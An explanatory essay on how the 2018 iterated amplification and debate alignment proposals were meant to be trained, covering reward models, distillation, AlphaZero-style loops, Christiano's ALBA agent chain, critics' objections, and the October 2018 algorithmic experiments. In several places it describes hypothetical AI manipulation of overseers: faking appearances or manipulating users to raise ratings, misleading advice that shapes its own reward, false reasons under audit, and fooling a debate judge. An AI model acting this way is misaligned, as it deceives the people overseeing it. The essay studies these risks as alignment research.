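# How the 2018 amplification and debate designs were meant to be trained, before pretrained language models

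## Amplification, debate and the machine learning of 2018

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on work that people can neither do themselves nor check unaided. Both belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Researchers at OpenAI proposed them in 2018. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described debate in May, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described amplification in October. Both designs reflect the machine learning of that year. Some of the most admired learning systems had taught themselves board games from scratch. Conversational programs were weak, and researchers had only begun to adapt networks trained on large amounts of text to other tasks.

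### Tasks without a training signal

The systems are neural networks, which are functions with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to improve the outputs, which requires a measure of how good the outputs are. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language post about the October paper, calls this measure the "training signal". Work on learning algorithms usually assumes that the signal already exists. In practice somebody has to produce it, and a system cannot learn the task without it.

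The signal differs between the two main kinds of training. In supervised learning, every example comes with the correct output, such as a picture of a handwritten digit with the label "7", and training adjusts the network so that its output is closer to the label. In reinforcement learning, the system isn't given correct outputs. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards, as when a game-playing program learns from its wins and losses.

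Christiano and colleagues crossed these two kinds of training with three sources for the signal and put an example in each cell:

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

A program can compute an algorithmic signal, such as the final score in a game of Go or whether a list is in order. No program can compute whether someone is driving well, but people can demonstrate or recognise good driving, so they can supply the signal. The right-hand column lists tasks for which neither programs nor people can supply a reliable signal. Someone comparing two plans for a city's transit system can state a preference, but it may be badly wrong. Waiting to see how the system performs would help,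 but each data point would take ten years.

By this account, most machine learning in 2018 belonged in the cells for image classification and game playing. Researchers were beginning to explore reinforcement learning from human judgments, which belonged in the cell with the driving example. They had no general method for the right-hand column.

One could train on a proxy that is easier to measure, but under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The amplification paper's example is user-reported satisfaction, which may be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society until a system starts to maximise it. The system may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The missing signal is therefore a safety problem as well as a limit on what machines can learn.

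Irving and colleagues reached the same gap by ordering tasks by how well a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A person can judge but not perform others, such as a backflip by a robot with unnatural controls. In the hardest tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to spot, and an explanation of the flaw may itself be flawed. Both proposals are bets that a person who cannot supply a training signal for these tasks alone may be able to do so with help from the systems being trained.

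### The two proposals

In amplification, a person, H, answers a hard question by breaking it into smaller ones, giving those to several copies of an AI agent, X, and combining their answers. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this team of H and the copies, and X learns from the team as it would ordinarily have learned from H alone. OpenAI gives the example of defending a computer network. Nobody can manage every detail of it, but a person can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. When the job has been divided far enough, the questions are ones a person can answer directly, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method needs H and several copies of X to do better than one copy alone, though not necessarily by much. Even a ten per cent improvement from ten agents would give X something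 to learn from.

In debate, two agents receive the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one agent might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport but can follow the exchange. The design depends on Irving and colleagues' explicit claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

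### Imitation, reward models and distillation

Both designs draw on techniques that researchers were already using. In imitation learning, a system trains to reproduce what a demonstrator does. For example, a Go program can learn from records of expert games, with a position as the input and the expert's move as the target. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, name two drawbacks: the demonstrator has to know how to do the task, and the imitator cannot end up much better than the demonstrator. They "pretrained" their game-playing agents to copy a person's play of the same video game, without using any text, before reinforcement learning began.

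A reward model does away with the demonstration. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent moving in a physics simulator or playing an Atari game, and asked which clip they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the choices. It assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, then the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

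exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, each has a one-half probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that probability to about 73 per cent. While the reward model learned from the comparisons, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward, and people compared new clips of its behaviour. Each comparison took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. This is progress on the middle column of the grid but not the right-hand one, because people must still be able to recognise good behaviour when they see it.

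Distillation takes its name from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). They trained ten speech-recognition networks, averaged their predictions, and then trained a single network to match the averages. A normally trained network classified 58.9 per cent of short stretches of sound correctly. The ten together reached 61.1 per cent, and the single copy reached 60.8 per cent with a tenth of the computation to run. Training on the averaged predictions helps because they contain more information than a label. An image of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that is still many times more likely than its being mistaken for a carrot, and a network trained on the probabilities can learn this difference. In amplification, distillation still means that a fast system learns from a slow one, but the fast system may also learn by reinforcement,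 with the slow one supplying the reward.

### The loop from board games

Run once, distillation yields a cheaper copy and nothing more. The picture changes if the copy can serve as a part in a better original, which a new copy can then learn from. Two groups showed in 2017 that this works. The more famous result is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go and no human games. It learned each game in a cycle:

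1. A network starts with random weights. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move, p, and a guess at the final result, v.
2. Before every move the program searches. It simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
3. The program picks moves from π for both sides until the game is over, and the rules supply the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
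4. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Step 4 minimises (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖². The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises departures from the search's choices, and the last keeps the weights θ small.

The cycle improves the network because the search plays better than the network that guides it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, measured this gap in AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that played only Go. They used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The finished network rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it simply played the move it ranked highest. Even without search, it was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten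 the European champion in 2015 and that rated 3,144 using a full search.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and then lost none of a hundred games against it. In the Go experiments, the researchers also compared self-play with imitation by training a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

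Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, arrived at the same cycle independently and named it expert iteration. The slow "expert" is a tree search and the fast "apprentice" is a network that imitates it. They tested the two halves of the cycle separately on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. First, a network learned to imitate a search of 10,000 simulations per move, until it won 87 of 162 games against that search. Then the researchers let the network guide the search, and the combination beat the original search in 97 per cent of games. The combination ran at half the speed, but doubling the length of the original search gave a win rate of only 56 per cent, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

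Anthony and colleagues also say that the speed of learning depends on how much better the improved expert is than the apprentice, and on how closely the next apprentice matches that expert. Both factors apply to amplification too. The title of their paper alludes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between quick intuition and slow reasoning. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, draws the same comparison but adds that nobody knows how similar the machine's processes are to human thought.

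Amplification keeps this cycle but replaces the tree search with H coordinating copies of X. X learns to give immediately the answer that the team reached slowly, and as X improves, so does the team. Debate borrows AlphaZero's self-play, in which copies of one player compete. Irving and colleagues treat AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go determine the winner. A novice cannot tell whether a single move by AlphaZero is good, but can ask another copy for a countermove, then ask for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the score can be counted.

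Amplification has no equivalent of z. In Go, a search that keeps choosing bad moves loses games, and the losses correct the network's estimates. Christiano and colleagues call the lack of an outside objective the key difference from expert iteration, because what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H divides questions and combines the replies. OpenAI says that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one up from scratch. If H combines answers badly, X will learn to do so too, and no final score will expose the mistake. Debate does have a final result, but it comes from a person whom a clever debater might fool.

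That July, AlexMennen (2018) pointed out another weakness in the comparison with Go in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. People tend to measure a Go program on a single axis, without distinguishing its capability from its alignment. An adviser on transit systems could become more capable and still pursue the wrong goal, so the cycle's success in Go is evidence about capability and little else.

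### Language systems in 2018

Both proposals were ultimately meant for questions in ordinary language, which the machine learning systems of 2018 handled poorly. Irving and colleagues named natural-language debate as their eventual goal, but wrote that unrestricted dialogue models "remain far from human performance" and that even evaluating them was difficult. Their machine experiment used images of digits. The amplification experiments used five algorithmic tasks, none of which involved ordinary language.

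Other researchers were already taking a different approach to language. For some years they had trained "word embeddings", lists of numbers that represent words, on unlabelled text and fed them into other systems. ELMo, a more recent method, instead fed in the internal states of a whole language model, a network that predicts text. Howard and Ruder had gone further and adapted an entire language model to sort documents into categories. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018) built on this work at OpenAI in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. OpenAI announced their model, the first GPT, on June 11, 2018, according to the copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki. That was after the debate paper and before the amplification paper.

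The researchers first trained GPT on more than 7,000 unpublished books to predict each next word or piece of a word from those before it. They then adapted it to each task separately, using labelled examples. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. On RACE, a set of reading questions from middle and high school exams, it scored 59.0 per cent, where the previous best was 53.3. On a task with only about 2,500 examples, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 56 per cent, less than an older system. These results are for choosing among fixed answers after training on each task, which is very different from arguing a case in front of a judge.

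Neither alignment design builds on this work. The debate paper cites no pretrained language model. GPT had not yet appeared, but ELMo and Howard and Ruder's method had. The amplification paper came out four months after GPT, from the same company. It cites the Transformer, the Google network architecture that GPT also uses, and its agent X is a Transformer. It does not cite ELMo, GPT or BERT, a pretrained model that Google released the same month. Missing citations are weak evidence of what people at OpenAI knew or discussed. The designs are better evidence, because X begins by answering at random, and Irving and colleagues picture two debaters who start out random and improve by beating each other.

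Few specialists saw much more in the new models at the time. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine oral history, the linguist R. Thomas McCoy recalls that his research team dismissed Transformers in 2017 as "a flash in the pan". Sam Bowman, then at New York University, remembers a background assumption after BERT that such models would not get much better without new breakthroughs. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), OpenAI's paper on GPT's successor, still described the machine learning systems of its day as "narrow experts".

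The amplification paper mentions language models once, in a remark about how many examples it takes to learn how H breaks up a question. Its experiments needed only tens of thousands, because a short program stood in for H. Christiano and colleagues warn that realistic tasks would need many more, since modelling H might require "a high-quality language model".

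## The 2016–2017 plan: a chain of agents that begins with a human expert

Paul Christiano, first author on the October 2018 paper, had been working on its central loop for more than two years. In February 2016 he published "ALBA: An explicit proposal for aligned AI", a blog post on how to train a reinforcement learner that stays aligned with its user. In March 2017 he restated the strategy in more general terms, as a way to achieve "benign" model-free reinforcement learning. A benign agent is, roughly, one that isn't working against the people it serves. A model-free agent learns which actions earn reward without building a separate model of the world for planning. Christiano thought the general strategy mattered much more than ALBA, which was one way of implementing it.

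Christiano wanted the plan to keep pace with whatever AI other people built. In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January 2017, he asked for an aligned version of each kind of AI system that works, nearly as efficient as the original (Christiano, 2017). If the aligned version is much less efficient, developers have a reason to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. The slides take model-free reinforcement learning as the system to match. Its algorithms can maximise a reward, so the problem is finding a reward worth maximising.

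### From the expert to an agent and back

Christiano's answer was to get the reward from a person at first, and then from the person working with agents that the person had already trained:

1. A person, H, trains a first agent, A₀. The slides suggest letting it imitate H, giving it feedback, or using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what H wants from what H does. A₀ is less capable than H but runs much faster.
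2. H works with many copies of A₀. H might spend an hour on a decision and consult A₀ thousands of times. This team is thousands of times slower than A₀ but should make better decisions.
3. The team takes over H's job as overseer and trains A₁, which runs as fast as A₀ and is more capable.
4. H works with copies of A₁, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano argues by induction that the chain should be safe. If the overseer is benign and the training method is sound, the new agent is benign, and if the method of teamwork is also sound, a team of such agents is benign too. H is assumed to be benign, so every later agent should be. Sound training requires what Christiano calls robustness, meaning that an agent may be incompetent in situations unlike its training but must not become harmful.

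Christiano acknowledged a gap in the argument that remains even if the methods are sound. An agent may be benign only with high probability, and the chance of failure may grow exponentially along the chain. If that chance started at one in a million and doubled with every agent, it would pass one half after nineteen doublings.

A possible remedy is to ask several copies the same question. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as reasonable, gives the example of agents that are right 80 per cent of the time. The majority of three such agents would be right about 90 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. Copies of one network tend to make the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Zhu lists whether amplification preserves alignment as one of the plan's open questions.

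Zhu also explains that imitation is only meant to get a new agent started, correcting the common misreading that each agent simply imitates the previous team, much as AlphaGo Zero's network imitates its search. Most of the assurance of alignment should come from reinforcement learning, in which the team rewards actions it approves of and questions the agent about its reasons. Thorough questioning takes a lot of effort, so the team does it at random and penalises deception severely, as a tax authority does with audits. An agent could still give false reasons. Zhu doesn't guarantee that it won't, but argues that honest answers are probably the easiest way to earn the reward.

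The audit requires an overseer more capable than the agent being audited. Zhu describes each round as two steps forward, when H works with copies of the current agent, and one step back, when that team trains the next agent. A₁ ends up stronger than A₀ but much weaker than the team that checks it.

### Cotra's summary

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the scheme its usual name, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in a guest post on Christiano's blog. The forum user habryka (2018) shared the post on March 5 of that year in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*.

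Cotra begins with a trade-off in training an AI personal assistant. Rewarding the assistant according to how satisfied its user is with the eventual consequences of its actions would let it discover strategies that no person would think of, but some of those strategies might exploit flaws in the reward. Training it to do what a human assistant does, or rewarding each action according to how reasonable it looks, is safer but restricts it to roughly human ability. IDA is an attempt to use only the safer kind of training and still produce an agent far more capable than a person.

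In Cotra's example, H first trains an assistant by imitation. H then has one copy find a time for a team meeting, another handle the lunch order and another handle the client's budget, and combines the results. Each copy does only what a human assistant would do, but together they do the work faster and better than H could alone. The next assistant learns to produce the combined results by itself.

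The pseudocode for the same procedure starts the agent A with random weights, then repeatedly replaces A with Distill(Amplify(H, A)). This is consistent with a chain that begins with a human expert, because a random agent is no help to H. The first "team" is in effect H working alone, so the first useful agent learns from a person.

It was less clear how good that agent had to be. Cotra assumes that imitation brings it close to human level, and says this would take much more powerful imitation learning than was then available. Christiano said in a forum exchange that the plan doesn't require the agent to be near human level. He expected the first agent to be better than people at some things and worse at others, as existing AI systems were.

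Zhu proposes starting the cycle instead with a question-answering system trained on all of Wikipedia. The system's detailed knowledge of the world would let it answer new questions about physics or social life. Zhu compares it to a much better Wolfram|Alpha, a website that computes answers to factual questions. The developers would restrict the system, for instance by limiting how long it can reflect. Zhu doesn't say how to train it, but the proposal includes training on text before the first round of amplification, which Cotra's pseudocode does not.

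### What limits each agent

Each agent can do roughly the tasks that its overseer can do and its learning algorithm can learn; a task must meet both conditions. Suppose that H can draft contracts and judge jokes but knows no Finnish, and that the algorithm can learn to draft contracts and translate Finnish but not to judge jokes. A₀ will then learn only to draft contracts. It won't learn to translate Finnish, because H can't tell good translations from bad ones and so can't reward the good ones.

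Amplification can remove the second limit. Using a dictionary and a grammar, a team that divides a Finnish text among many copies may be able to recognise a good translation, and A₁ can then learn to produce one. No agent in the chain can learn to produce jokes unless someone finds a better algorithm.

As the example suggests, abilities don't lie on a single scale. Christiano treats them as a lattice, in which one agent may be better at one task and worse at another, so that neither ranks above the other. The overlap between overseer and algorithm is then the highest level that lies below both. He sketches an argument that the chain eventually reaches whatever the algorithm can learn. It needs three conditions:

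- For every level of ability short of the maximum, there is some agent below that level whose team with H is above it.
- A more capable agent makes for a team that is at least as capable.
- Training produces an agent with at least the overlap of the overseer's ability and the algorithm's.

Suppose the chain stalled at some level below the algorithm's limit. By the first condition, some agent below that level would form a team above it. The chain must produce an agent at least as good as that one, and by the second condition, this agent's team is also above that level. By the third, the next agent improves to match that team, as far as the algorithm allows, so the chain can't have stalled there.

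The conclusion is attractive because the aligned agent would match the best that reinforcement learning could produce. Christiano acknowledges that the argument rests on a leaky abstraction of "capabilities". Most of the difficulty is in the first condition, which requires, in effect, that a person with helpers never gets permanently stuck on any kind of thinking.

### The cost of the chain

Matching the best agents is of little use if it costs a hundred times as much. Christiano wanted the extra cost, as a fraction of the total, to shrink towards zero as the underlying algorithms improved. For a single agent he divided it into three factors:

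1. how much reward learning and robustness slow down training;
2. how often training calls on the overseer, as a fraction of the calls to the agent;
3. how many times more expensive the overseer is than the agent.

The second and third multiply, since together they give the cost of oversight:

total overhead = factor 1 + (factor 2 × factor 3)

He wrote that he would be happy with values like 10% + (0.01% × 1000) = 20%. In this example, the overseer costs 1,000 times as much as the agent, but training calls it only once for every 10,000 calls to the agent, so oversight adds 10 per cent.

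The result depends heavily on the second factor, how often the overseer is called. Christiano introduces it with the example of one call to the overseer per hundred calls to the agent. With the same thousandfold difference in cost, oversight would then add 1,000 per cent to the cost of training. Even the favourable figure of 0.01 per cent can involve a lot of human labour. If training took a billion calls to the agent, there would be 100,000 calls to the overseer. At an hour of H's time each, that is about fifty years of full-time work for one person.

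A fourth factor is the number of agents. If each of N agents takes equally long to train, the chain takes N times as long as one agent, which Christiano thought would make the scheme unworkable. The earlier agents are less capable, however, and may need less training. If each takes a fifth as long as the one after it, then the agents before the last add

1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

of the last agent's training time. The whole chain, however long, costs only 25 per cent more than its final member. Developers might also save work by starting each agent from the weights of the one before.

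Nobody had measured any of these quantities. Christiano called a low first factor "plausible but far from certain", and Cotra left the cost of training an open question. In a written exchange in 2018, Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal to the plan.

### One agent in place of many

The other way to avoid the work of training many agents is to train only one. In this collapsed version of the plan, a single agent A helps H decide what reward A gets while A is being trained. Christiano thought this was closer to how people did machine learning and more likely to be practical. He said he would be surprised to see an explicit sequence of separate agents work. The X of the October 2018 paper is a single agent of this kind.

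The collapse creates a new danger because A now influences its own reward. If A gives H misleading advice that leads H to reward A for misleading advice, training will reinforce that behavior, and the manipulation will sustain itself. It is harder for this cycle to start in the chain, where A₁'s reward comes from H and the finished A₀, which A₁ cannot influence.

Christiano named two defences. H can sometimes judge without A's help, or H can consult an older version of A, a trick that researchers sometimes used to stabilise self-play. Both bring back part of the sequence that the collapse was supposed to remove, though perhaps more efficiently. Separate agents also let developers raise ability gradually, so that each overseer stays ahead of the agent it trains. Christiano saw no straightforward way to do this with one agent in continuous training. He therefore recommended analysing the explicit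 chain first, even though he expected people to use the collapsed version.

### The missing learning algorithm

Christiano also wrote ALBA as a computer program, using mocked-up AI capabilities, to specify exactly how the system would work. The GitHub repository *alba*, by paulfchristiano, describes each part. One file defines stand-ins for five learning methods: reinforcement learning, imitation, a hybrid of the two, and "transparent" versions of reinforcement learning and the hybrid. The main function, ALBA(H, n), is supposed to return an agent that is aligned with H and much smarter than H. It wouldn't work until someone replaced the transparent hybrid with a real algorithm for combining imitation and reinforcement learning.

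A runnable version uses a "memoizer" in place of a learning algorithm. The memoizer stores what an agent did in each situation and refers every new situation back to that agent. The user receives a message and types "view" to open part of it, "ask" to put a subquestion to a new agent, or "reply" to send back an answer. The program is hard to get to do anything, according to its description, since the memoizer can't generalise and any question that differs from the stored ones goes back to the user.

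So the system for splitting up questions worked, but the part that would learn from the answers was a placeholder. The January 2017 slides have the same gap. Their code fragment imports "RL" ready-made from a module called "capabilities", then defines a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent" whose body is just an ellipsis.

Christiano left the learning algorithm unspecified partly on purpose. He wanted the design to keep working as its ingredients improved, and a design tied to the algorithms of 2016 would soon have been obsolete. But any algorithm used in it has to learn from an overseer's demonstrations and rewards, with very few calls to the overseer. A better learning algorithm would not have been enough, because according to the repository, the system also had "deal-breaking problems" on the alignment side, which meant that it definitely wouldn't be aligned if someone ran it with powerful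 AI.

### AI made by learning alone

The plan covers only the parts of an AI system that learn. Jessica Taylor (2017), in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, regards this as a serious restriction. ALBA can match a rival's ability to recognise objects, because there is feedback on whether it recognised them correctly. It can't match abilities that don't come from feedback, such as philosophy. A person can grade philosophical arguments, but the grader needs some way of thinking about philosophy that the grades don't explain. Taylor adds that a powerful AI might come from copying the organisation of the brain, from natural selection in one large simulated world, or from people who understand reasoning well enough to program it, none of which gives ALBA a learning algorithm to work with.

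Christiano accepted that AI could draw on techniques other than learning, but he argued that learning was the dominant component of powerful AI and posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. When he tried to analyse the alternatives, including evolution, he also got stuck on learning. In another exchange he said that one could build an entire AI from learning alone, by evolution or model-free reinforcement learning. He considered this the most likely possibility, "even though it's not particularly likely".

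In the March 2017 post, Christiano gave the basic strategy a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", of eventually producing benign, state-of-the-art agents by model-free reinforcement learning. This estimate covers only one type of AI, which he didn't think especially likely to be the one that mattered. He named reinforcement learning with extensive planning as a probable obstacle. Cotra and Zhu both illustrate the loop with AlphaGo Zero, which appeared later that year and relies on such planning in its tree search. Neither of the two routes Christiano named starts by training a network to predict text.

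### Can the loop improve without a score?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out a long list of objections in March 2018. Several concern the claim that a team of benign agents is itself benign. Christiano had once described to him an arrangement in which people live for a single day and pass messages to one another, and nobody sees the whole. Yudkowsky argued that if none of them understands what the whole is doing, their good intentions cannot guide it. Zhu gives a small-scale example in which one group of agents, asked to increase YouTube's revenue, proposes to increase views. Another group, which doesn't know the original aim, does this by counting every view three times.

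Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on any general rule that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He aimed to combine agents in ways that improve their decisions without introducing harmful optimisation. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into pieces, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

Yudkowsky also objects to the comparison with Go, where the final score keeps the program on course. He asks what would happen without one. In his example, a recurrent network, which repeatedly processes its own internal state, makes somewhat better Go moves the longer it runs. A second network learns to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps. The first network continues from that state for another 200 steps, the second learns to jump to the result, and so on. One might expect the play to improve forever while the network goes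 on "trying to win".

If running the original network longer stops helping at some point, copying can't take it past that point and only gets it there faster. The network has no outside score to show whether its latest opinion is better or worse than the one before. Amplification, which also lacks a score, can go only as far as H's own thinking would eventually lead.

Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he believed that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

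The disagreement is therefore about whether human thinking has a ceiling like the imaginary network's, and how much the time limit lowers it. This is the chain argument's first condition again, which Yudkowsky's network fails. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. But he understood the plan to involve agents that start out less intelligent than Christiano and run for a day at most, since nobody could collect enough examples from people who each took a month. He asked how a succession of agents who can each learn some algebra in a day would ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced technique for training neural networks that has no everyday analogy. Christiano proposed running the experiment, though on different tasks, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. Neither man had evidence to settle the question.

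### Why not learn from people directly?

A later forum discussion raised a simpler doubt about whether the team is needed. In the distillation step, the agent learns to answer hard questions from examples the team has produced. If it can do that, it might also be able to learn from examples produced by a person.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that it could, but inefficiently. There are two ways to get a better agent. One is to improve the examples by amplifying whatever produces them. The other is to train the agent to match the existing examples more closely, by collecting more examples of the same kind and using better techniques. Shah thought the second method alone might eventually work, but he expected alternating between the two to be much more efficient.

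The questioner suspected that amplification was just a source of more data. Shah insisted that the data must be *better*, meaning that the team's answer should resemble what the agent would say if it thought for longer. He illustrated this with a version of the scheme without machine learning, in which he gets 2ᵗ days to think about a question at round t. He begins with one day, and at t = 13 he has 8,192 days, or about 22 years. That was roughly as long as the questioner had been alive, and Shah hoped it would be enough to answer anything the questioner could answer in a day.

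Donald Hobson gave a mathematical example in the same discussion. Suppose that an agent needs 10,000 examples to learn to prove theorems as hard as Fermat's last theorem. People can't supply that many such proofs, but they can supply answers to exam questions, so the agent learns those first. A person with the agent's help can then solve, in an hour, problems that break down into exam questions, and the agent trains on the solutions. With each round, the person and the agent can solve harder problems. Hobson doubted that this process would reach Fermat's last theorem with a person of average mathematical ability, or even with Euclid, because some parts of modern mathematics take longer than a few hours just to define.

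The case for amplification over direct learning is thus strong when someone has to produce each human example specifically for training and the hard ones take days or years, but weaker if people have already produced a vast number of examples for other reasons and a machine can read them. Shah touched on this possibility at the end of the discussion. He suspected that Christiano would call IDA plausibly competitive on cost with reinforcement learning from a fixed reward function. But he added that people might come to train systems in some completely different way, "e.g. GPT-2 style language models", and he found it very hard to predict how IDA would compare with that.

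## The October 2018 amplification experiments on five algorithmic tasks

Christiano's ALBA program had a placeholder for its learning algorithm. In the October 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the placeholder with a neural network and trained it on five kinds of mathematical puzzle. Its teacher could break a puzzle into parts but couldn't solve a hard one outright. The network still learned all five kinds nearly as fast as a network trained on the correct answers. In July 2019, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller wrote in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that the paper on these experiments was the only one that had implemented the scheme.

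The general proposal leaves many choices open, and the experiments mostly take the simplest option. X learns to answer questions by supervised learning, with the team's answers as labels. Evan Hubinger later named this version "imitative amplification" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). This version leaves out reinforcement learning, which Zhu expected to provide most of the assurance of alignment. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that learns from the team.

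### Four processes at once

X needs millions of examples, more than any person could work through, even with help. So a second network, H', learns to imitate H. It learns only to choose the next subquestion and to decide what to conclude from X's replies. Since H' never has to solve a whole problem alone, it should need far fewer examples than X.

Four processes run in parallel throughout training:

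1. The program draws a question, Q, and H answers it with X's help. H asks a subquestion Q₁ and X gives a subanswer A₁. This happens a fixed number of times, k, and then H gives a final answer, A. The program stores the whole transcript: (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. H' trains on the transcripts to predict each of H's decisions, meaning the subquestions and the final answer.
3. The program draws many more questions, and H' and X answer them together in the same way. This time the program keeps only the question and the final answer.
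4. X trains on these pairs to give the final answer directly, without subquestions.

H' has to keep training as X improves, because H's decisions depend on X's replies, which change during training. If H' were trained only on the first transcripts, it would mostly learn to predict how H responds to nonsensical replies from X.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah explains the method by starting from an enormous tree of people, each of whom divides a question and hands the parts to others, until the parts are easy enough to answer directly. Such a tree could in theory produce correct labels for very hard questions, but it would be impractical to run. Amplification uses only a single level, in which H divides the question once and X answers the parts. X can do this because it has already learned from one-level teams that answered easier questions. If all goes well, X learns to approximate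 the full tree's answers.

Once trained, X is an ordinary network that answers a question in one go. Questions are divided into subquestions only to produce its training data. Some other researchers at the time were instead building recursive networks, which break a problem into parts every time they run.

### Five puzzles and how to divide them

In the experiments, H was a short hand-written program rather than a person. OpenAI said in its announcement that using a human would have introduced complications, and that it planned to use people later. The researchers chose problems with known algorithms and pretended not to know the algorithms.

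Every question comes with a "context", a list of facts such as the edges of a graph. X receives the whole list. H can learn about it only by asking X or by asking "primitive questions", such as whether an edge joins two particular points, which the program answers immediately and correctly. This imitates a situation in which the context is, say, a hundred-page design document that a person can't take in whole but can look at in small parts as needed.

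The table lists the five tasks at full size. The last column shows how many times H had to do its part during training.

| Task | Context | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rearrangement of 64 items | Where does an item end up after k moves, for k from 2 to 63? | Ask for half the moves twice, and add a single move if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | A table for a function f, and 64 variables, each defined as a constant or as f of two earlier variables | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, ask for the two earlier values, look up f | 6,000 |
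| Wildcard search | A function that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | What is the sum over all strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | 64 points in eight separate trees, with one labelled point in each tree | What is the label in the tree that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way from x to the labelled one, then ask the same question about that point | 20,000 |
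| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way edges | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the way, ask how far it is from there, and add one | 24,000 |

Permutation powering is the easiest to follow. A permutation σ rearranges a set of items, and its kth power, σᵏ, is the result of doing this k times. Suppose that there are only eight items, and that σ moves 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1, while 3, 5 and 8 change places among themselves. Where does item 1 end up after 13 moves? H's rule is to halve the power:

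σ¹³(1) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(1)))

H first asks X for σ⁶(1). If X has already learned 6th powers, it answers 4. H then asks for σ⁶(4), and X answers 6. The one remaining move is a primitive question, whose answer is that σ moves 6 to 2. The team's answer is 2, and X trains to give this answer directly.

Without X, H would also have to break each 6th power into two 3rd powers, and each 3rd power into three single moves. The full calculation would then take 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 look-ups. The 63rd power would take 63 look-ups, and each further binary digit in k roughly doubles the work. Wildcard search has the same difficulty, since a pattern of six stars fits 64 strings and H, following the rule, would eventually look up all of them. OpenAI describes the work of piecing everything together by hand as exponential.

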